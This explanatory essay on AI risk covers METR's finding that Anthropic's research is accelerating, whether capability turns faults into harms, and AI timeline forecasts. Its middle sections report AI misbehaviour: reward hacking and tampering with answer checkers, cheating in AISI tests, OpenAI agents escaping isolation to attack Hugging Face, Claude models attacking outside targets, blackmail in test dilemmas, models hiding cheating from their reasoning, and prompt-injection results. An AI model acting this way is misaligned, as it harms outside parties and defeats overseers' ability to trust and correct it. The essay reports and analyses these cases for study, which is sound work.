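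Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a sensible reason for secrecy if METR's conclusion is correct, but secrecy could also help to hide weak evidence. However, METR's staff saw the evidence, and most of those on the project came to believe the twofold figure.

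Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several limits to METR's independence that METR disclosed. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety research.

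Anthropic later came to agree with METR on one point. It had set itself a threshold of two years' progress in one year, and in its public August report it estimated a speed-up of less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, METR obtained a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

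None of these figures covers work that is hard to grade. METR warns that it may have overestimated the speed-up because of this omission, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the speed-up, since some of the growth rates it saw had recently risen again.

### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

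That share is too small to explain a twofold speed-up by itself. If it means a quarter of researchers' time, freeing all of that time would let them do the rest of their work about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, and that is what Anthropic's staff told METR. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data but completed none autonomously.

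AI has advanced more in some stages of AI research than in others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI has made the most obvious progress with the coding that experiments require. It can also reproduce published results when it has the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on a benchmark of this skill rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. There is less evidence about choosing what to study, although in one early experiment AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which of two ideas would score higher on benchmarks. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers at Anthropic told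 METR of "signs of life".

So a feedback loop probably exists at Anthropic, with people still directing it. But a single rise in the growth rate doesn't show how strong the loop is. If a coding assistant doubles the speed of research only once, growth continues at the new, faster rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model has to speed up research further, by enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

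### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

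These figures are evidence against forecasts that assume constant returns to research, but they don't rule out strong feedback. An 18-fold increase means research effort doubled a little over four times, while chips went through about 20 doublings. In the simple model, that makes β only about a fifth of λ. If better chips had supplied the researchers who designed the next chips, progress would have accelerated sharply even though new ideas were getting harder to find.

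With the economy-wide figures, by contrast, a feedback loop would fade quickly. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it rises by about 30% in the 13 years that research effort takes to double, so β is more than twice λ. We don't know whether AI research is more like chip design or the whole economy. An argument that the loop would fade because ideas get harder to find is incomplete unless it shows that they get harder to find fast enough.

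### Experiments that need chips

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and the tests take computing power. A million AI researchers could propose far more training methods than a company had the chips to test, so somebody would still have to choose which few to try. If experiments take up half of a project's time, doing the thinking and coding instantly could at most double the speed of research. Some of the best algorithms also show their full value only in large, expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that these limits, and the ordinary difficulties of fitting AI into a company's work, could dampen the acceleration, but they still think some speed-up is plausible.

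Better software weakens this objection, because it lets the same chips run more experiments. AI might also choose experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. METR looked for limits from algorithms, data and computing power, including computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the finding. A year is also short compared with the time needed to build a chip factory.

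A shortage of training data may limit what the loop can improve. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can most easily make its own training data where answers are quick to check, so feedback could be strong in programming and mathematics while other fields progressed much more slowly.

### Naam's estimate and the rising bill

Naam makes the most direct case against an explosion. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and eventually to work on itself without human help. But he estimates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the ratio of λ to β, the ratio is between 0.1 and 0.2. With β at 1 and a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would then take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the one before.

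In September Naam saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated, but two months later METR found an acceleration in models he had no way of examining. He also pointed out that OpenAI's systems could reliably complete only short research tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory alone, but an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save its users a great deal of time. His central point, that full automation would not remove diminishing returns, still holds. A feedback loop can double the pace of research for a while and still be too weak to sustain the acceleration. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

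The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas raise a related objection about cost, which the economics writer Noah Smith summarises in his Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They agree that AI progress has accelerated, but argue that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They estimated an economic model of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

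METR's study resolves only part of this. It found that training compute had not started to grow faster, so Anthropic's acceleration did not come just from scaling up its training runs more quickly. But compute was growing both before and after October 2025, and the company was also paying for the AI agents that did the research. To find out whether the loop could sustain itself, somebody would have to hold spending and chips constant and see whether progress still sped up. No leading company wants to run that experiment, though a shortage of money or chips might create similar conditions.

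On present evidence, AI probably speeds up AI research, at least at one leading company. The case for a self-sustaining explosion is much weaker, because it requires β to be no larger than λ, and nobody has measured either number well for AI.

### How much the argument needs feedback

Feedback could make the forecast dates much earlier. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons would reach the length of a working life in about three and a half years. If feedback made each doubling take 0.81 times as long as the last, this would take about 17 months. With an initial doubling time of two years, which is closer to the slow improvement in reliability on real work, it would take 23 years without feedback and just under ten with it. These figures are only illustrations, because doubling software efficiency need not double the time horizon. But they show that strong feedback would change slow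 forecasts the most.

The case for concern about limited systems does not depend on this acceleration. Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the debate matters much in practice, since AI is already better than people at many things and is still improving rapidly. A customer-service company that expects to use far more capable models in ten years has much the same reason to think about their faults whether growth is steady or accelerating.

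Feedback matters more for how people might prepare. Ord warns that it could make the jumps between successive models larger, leaving less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable systems. Chan and colleagues add that laws, training for displaced workers and other human responses already take years and may not speed up along with AI. Yann LeCun hopes that people will develop countermeasures as AI gradually improves. This is reasonable if the feedback is weak, but if it is strong, people may have to develop some countermeasures before they have seen the systems they are meant to address.

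## Asking whether greater capability brings greater danger

Growth in capability, even growth that speeds itself up, does not show that anyone will get hurt. Chess programs went from losing to amateurs to beating the world champion and remained harmless. The case for worrying about limited systems therefore depends on the argument's fourth premise, that greater capability can turn harmless faults into serious ones unless safety improves as quickly.

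Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the idea that more capable AI is necessarily more dangerous. They argue that the danger from a system that acts by itself also depends on how freely it acts, what it can reach, how long it keeps running and how weak its safeguards are. A chess program, for example, has enormous ability but almost none of these other sources of danger.

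### How a harmless fault becomes serious

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tends to guess when it doesn't know the answer. While it only answers questions about deliveries, the worst result is that a customer waits at home on the wrong day. A habit like this can become more serious in four ways.

A more capable system may act for longer without review. A person can check the answer to a single question, but an agent that works for many hours builds its later steps on its earlier ones. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the agent has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without one.

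Operators may also give an assistant more access as its model improves, because most of its ability goes unused if it can't act on anything. A wrong guess does more harm once the assistant can issue refunds, and far more if a hospital uses the same model to update patients' records.

A more capable system can also find ways to meet its goal that its designers never considered. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a model in training finds an unintended solution that still earns a high score. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that AI testers need to think harder about such loopholes as models get better at solving problems. A weak model with the same flawed goal may do no harm because it never finds the loophole.

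Finally, people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system. A chatbot that agrees to write malicious software does little harm if the software doesn't work. But in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, a criminal used Claude as an agent for data theft and extortion, and Claude helped choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect AI to let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts.

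Operators decide how long a system runs and what it may access, so a more capable system need not run longer or have more access. Operators have less control over loopholes and misuse, because the skills that let a model repair a network also help it break into one.

### One fault, from a boat race to a security alert

Reward hacking is the easiest fault to trace from toy systems to powerful ones. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same targets. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race, though its boat kept catching fire. This did no harm because the boat existed only in the game.

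Pan and colleagues tested what happens to this fault as a program gets stronger in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained simulated agents on a slightly wrong score, the *proxy reward*, and separately measured what the designers wanted, the *true reward*. They varied the agents' ability by changing the size of the model, the length of its training or the precision of its actions. As the models grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small models let a car merge onto a busy motorway, but larger ones kept it stopped on the slip road, which raised the average because the more numerous cars already on the motorway never had to slow down.

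In some cases, the models behaved acceptably up to a certain size, beyond which the true reward dropped sharply. The researchers called this a *phase transition*. A designer who had tested only the smaller models would have seen nothing wrong. However, the simulations were small and the team chose flawed scores on purpose, so the results show how ability changes the effect of a flawed score but provide little evidence of how common such flaws are.

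Language models can learn the same trick. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model called Qwen3-4B earned rewards for solving programming problems, but it could also tamper with the program that checked its answers. Within about 100 training steps, it learned to cheat without being told to in every run the researchers observed, and it then cheated 79% of the time when they tested it. But in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of loophole, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for loopholes. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models learned much more readily. So training doesn't always produce cheating, even when models have the opportunity.

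Even trivial cases of cheating may deserve attention. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* graded cheats on a five-step scale, with the lowest step for harm so small that anyone would be unlikely to complain. Models trained on low-harm cheats also cheated in cases outside their training examples.

The fault starts to cost money when agents do paid work. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety noticed that an agent doing freelance design might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A year earlier, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the Center's freelance jobs, and a researcher there called the output garbage. The best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of those jobs, so clients have more reason to trust the work they receive.

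In tests of hacking ability, the fault comes closer to affecting real computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while following set rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% to 14.1% for four of them, over 475 runs each. Once, when a setup mistake had made the task impossible, the model kept trying to cheat until its attempts reached AISI's own systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

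### The incidents of July 2026

In July the same fault affected a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and it had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated began to communicate with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and gained unauthorised access to its servers. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. They joined even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

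*Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports similar incidents in which Claude models began attacking outside targets in three evaluations and Claude Mythos 5 tried to hack real-world targets during a cybersecurity test at AISI. Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models, and planned to have METR independently review the incidents.

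These incidents all happened during tests, not in ordinary use. But they do show that greater capability can give a system the means to do harm. The boat-racing program also pursued its score in a way that nobody intended, but it couldn't hurt anyone. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and added that it might be the last one. The incidents support calling it a major warning shot, but they aren't evidence of whether it will be the last.

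### Systematic errors and erratic ones

The danger also depends on whether a system's errors are consistent. One that pursues the same wrong aim every time can make progress towards it, while one that blunders at random mostly causes accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving models each question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

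error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. Suppose a model always recommends a dose 5 mg too high. Its bias² is 25 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. If half its answers are 5 mg too high and half are 5 mg too low, the bias is 0, the variance is 25 and the incoherence is 1. The average dose is correct in the second case, but patients are no safer because every dose is still off by 5 mg.

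The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain it.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become less consistent. For example, if bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 9 to 4, total error drops from 25 to 5, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 36% to 80%.

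Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is more reassuring about the risk of a machine takeover than about the risk of accidents in, for example, a hospital's drug supply. The finding is also limited because their tests had known right answers and used models from 2025. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked towards one unintended purpose for days, which looks much more like a systematic error than an accident. The behaviour came from reward hacking, a fault that Hägele and colleagues had already said deserves more attention.

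### What early fixes can hide

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains how companies' success in correcting the faults they notice could mislead people into expecting AI systems to get safer as they get more capable. His story begins with customer-service assistants that are too limited to have ambitious aims. They give false information about products, explain how to do illegal things or insult customers. Some refuse to answer reasonable questions because their training punished them for saying the wrong thing. The companies set up situations that provoke these faults and train the assistants to avoid them. As the faults become rare, some people conclude that market incentives are enough to ensure safety.

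Later in the story, AI systems do scientific research and manage money. Some fake data to get a good rating, or steal when told to make a profit. The companies respond as before, and recorded incidents become rare again. One character has a chart showing that more powerful systems cause fewer incidents, and extends the line to zero. Another replies that the systems may simply have become better at not getting caught.

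Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that training can correct only the misbehaviour that somebody detects. If examiners catch every theft, the rules "never steal" and "steal only when nobody will find out" are rewarded equally. Whenever they miss one, the second rule is rewarded more. Suppose a company records 80 of the 100 incidents that happen each month, and only 8 a month after retraining. That drop could mean that 10 incidents now happen and the company still catches 80% of them, or that 100 still happen and it catches 8%.

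Karnofsky's story is an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens, but real data from 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. AISI used a language model to detect broken rules in its study of cheating, and it warns that this monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher than reported. When asked about their own cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, which we would not expect from systems that had learned to conceal long-term plans.

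### Training that carries over

Anthropic has tested the kind of fix that worries Karnofsky, along with some better ones. In 2025, it found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer, or do something equally bad, in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also gave ethical reasons, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

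Direct practice of this kind improved results on the original test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits. The researchers warn that it can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. A company that watched only the original test would have had the false confidence that Karnofsky described.

A different kind of training carried over much better. The team wrote conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of direct practice, and produced the best overall score on the broader audit. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

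Two OpenAI studies give mixed results on how far safety training generalizes. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about aligned AI changed behaviour in situations close to the training material, but made no difference to how models behaved as agents. In the other study, rewarding models for beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour and made the models harder to push into doing harm. These experiments are good evidence that safety training can carry over to situations its designers did not foresee, which it must do for safety to keep pace with capability. Developers still have to test whether a particular method does this.

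### Cheating does not rise with capability

The strongest models did not cheat most in tests by Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, so capability alone does not produce misbehaviour. The company launched a public tracker of the results on December 1. It pays for the tests itself and controls the findings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which roughly tie for the top of Epoch's index, cheated in 0.8% and 4.1% of runs, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

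Models rank differently depending on the fault being measured. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted these attacks best, failing within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while an open model from Nvidia failed 94.3% of the time. Results also depend on the test used. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's tracker but in 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. Grok reached 78% on CheatBench.

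Capability was also a poor predictor in other comparisons. AISI saw no clear trend in cheating as models improved, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. In a 2025 contest described in The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models, and the organisers found little connection between a model's capability and its security.

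All these comparisons mix models from different companies, so differences in training could hide an effect of capability. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way, as Pan and colleagues did with their simulated agents. The comparisons still refute the claim that more capable systems must misbehave more often.

### Why fewer faults can do more harm

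A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee less harm, because the total also depends on how often a system has the chance to misbehave and what each fault costs:

expected harm = number of chances × fault rate × average harm per fault

In this invented example, a company replaces a limited assistant with an agent that can buy supplies. The agent's fault rate is 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

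| | Customer-service assistant | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to cheat each month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fault rate | 10% | 0.8% |
| Faults each month | 100 | 80 |
| Average harm per fault | $5 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm each month | $500 | $160,000 |

The assistant cheats 12.5 times as often as the agent, but the agent does 320 times as much harm. To bring its total down to the assistant's $500, the agent would have to cheat only once in 40,000 chances. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes a similar warning from the tracker that small rates add up because agents get such chances many times a day. With 20 chances a day, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would act dishonestly about every six days.

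The company could change this result without changing the model by capping the loss from any one purchase. With a $100 cap, the expected harm would be at most $8,000. The calculation also leaves out the agent's savings, which may far exceed its costs, so it can't determine whether the company should use the agent. But it shows that falling fault rates don't necessarily mean harm is falling.

### Uneven ability, power and stupid machines

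Melanie Mitchell's objection that narrow skill and general intelligence do not lie on one scale applies to danger as well as to progress. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't physically move the pieces. If AI systems are very good at some things and very bad at others, we can't infer much from a rising index about what they might do. This is a sound criticism of the index, but a system can do serious harm without being good at everything. An uneven system can be more dangerous than a balanced one if it is better at acting than at judging when to act. OpenAI's agents, for example, were skilled enough to break into a company's servers but were wrong about how their own test checked their work.

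A related objection is that ability is not power. A brilliant prisoner is still in prison, and Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish intelligence from resources and from the ability to coordinate with others. The objection defeats any argument that goes straight from superior intelligence to control of the world. It is weaker against a modest concern about limited systems, because people deliberately give capable systems power. In July the agents also obtained access that nobody had given them, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers. The attack faded after many of their runs had ended and it had produced little that helped them cheat.

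Other critics think the real danger comes from machines too stupid for their jobs. Opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American missile-defence plan, pointed out that the system would have had to react within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve the decision. Earlier warning systems had mistaken the rising moon and a flock of geese for missiles, and people had caught the mistakes. On this view, worrying about superior machines distracts us from the danger of inferior ones, and greater capability is part of the solution because a better detector can tell the moon from a missile.

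For a fixed job, that is often right. But people who see a system do well tend to give it harder work and less supervision, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more erratic on longer tasks. The danger depends on how a system's ability compares with the demands of its job, and both can rise together. These critics therefore have their own reason to worry about limited systems, even if those systems never become much more capable.

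### How experts ranked the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks that AI poses over the next five years. In late 2025, they ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

"Dangerous capabilities", which included deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5, with competition between developers and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Dangerous capabilities also had the highest estimated chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, at 21.5%, though a catastrophe could mean a $100 billion loss or a million deaths.

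The ranking changed when the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities came joint fourth with 21.6%. This may be because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but could choose their top concerns from all 24. Specialists in dangerous capabilities may understand the risk better than their colleagues, or people who already feared it may have been more likely to specialise in it.

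The study can't show whether capability leads to danger, because its definition of dangerous capabilities included the potential to cause mass harm. It is more informative about safeguards. When the experts assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. On average, they expected precautions to remove almost half of the risk without making the systems less capable, though they may have imagined quite different measures because the study described the precautions only vaguely.

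## Estimating when, with honest uncertainty

Precautions take time to develop, so it matters how soon more capable systems will arrive. No one can give a reliable date, but forecasters can estimate how likely different dates are, and we can check how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Spreads and milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when an AI company will have an *automated coder*. This is an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave three dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can.

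| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland saw a 10% chance of an automated coder within ten months and a 10% chance of none before late 2070. A newspaper would probably print only the 50% dates, which are medians, and leave out this range. Halstead's median is only a year earlier than Lifland's, but their 90% dates are 20 years apart.

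Spreads like these are lopsided because AI can't arrive before today but could take many decades, so the most likely year is usually earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and spreads the other 55% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030 or later.

A date also means little without a milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that the panel's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five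 times what a person costs. Two people who quoted these dates without the milestones would seem to disagree by 20 years, though both dates came from the same panel.

Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other things people mean by a timeline, such as the time until AI visibly changes the physical world or until human decisions can no longer affect the outcome. Anyone developing safeguards needs to finish before the second of these points, which would be hard to recognise even as it passed.

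Researchers can disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews gave 103 researchers a definition that required AGI to perform at the level of a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed and 4% thought nobody could ever build it.

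### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

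Simon and Minsky's forecasts were wrong even though few people knew more about AI. They also gave deadlines without saying how confident they were. A reader in 1965 could not tell whether Simon was almost certain of his forecast or thought it only slightly more likely than not.

Prominent people still make bold predictions with early deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five of these predictions by September, and only one had come true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiology would end as a human job and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately tracks the loudest forecasts. Another failed prediction, that AI would write 90% of code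 by 2025, looks more premature than foolish now that AI writes much of the code at AI companies.

### Surveys that kept moving earlier

Surveys draw on more than a few famous experts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the longest series of surveys asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They ran a newer survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median predicted dates from all four surveys.

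| Survey | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 2022 figure as 2060, which means the next year's estimate was 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system moved even further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

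When a forecast keeps moving in the same direction, the forecasters are probably adjusting too slowly. Someone who expects next year's news to make their estimate earlier should make it earlier now. Three changes are not many, and different researchers answered each time. But results on shorter-term questions also suggest that experts have recently underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent batch of those problems.

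The survey dates also depend heavily on wording. In 2024, Grace's team asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median answer for every *task*. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so these answers can't both be right. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

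The same survey asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18%. About a quarter of respondents said 25% or more. The question set no deadline, so the answers aren't comparable with estimates for the next five years. Only 10% of the researchers invited replied, and Grace's team thinks the sample underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The survey shows that serious worry is common among AI researchers, but their median estimate for an unprecedented event is weak evidence of its probability.

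### A forecast that was mostly right

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". In April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the publication date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. The flood of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted had not appeared. He also expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022.

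Alexander was helping Kokotajlo with a new forecast when he wrote this, so he was not an independent judge. And anyone looking back can find a good forecast among many bad ones. Even so, a detailed description of four years is much harder to get right by luck than a single date.

Accurate forecasts over a few years are only a limited guide to who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, among people who forecast AI progress in 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Two people can correctly predict next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to machines that run a laboratory.

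### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

Alexander was helping with *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in April 2025 in which AI starts to speed up its own development and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 as the team's prediction.

The table shows how their median forecasts later changed. The forecasts are for when AI will at least match top human experts at nearly all mental work. Most of the figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

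| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland first moved his forecast later because of corrections to the team's model and evidence that AI tools had been slowing programmers down. In December the team released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Some newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new model's output. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years.

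By spring 2026 the evidence instead pointed to shorter timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised measurements and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

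The largest change followed METR's study of Anthropic. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system better at AI research than any human team would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply.

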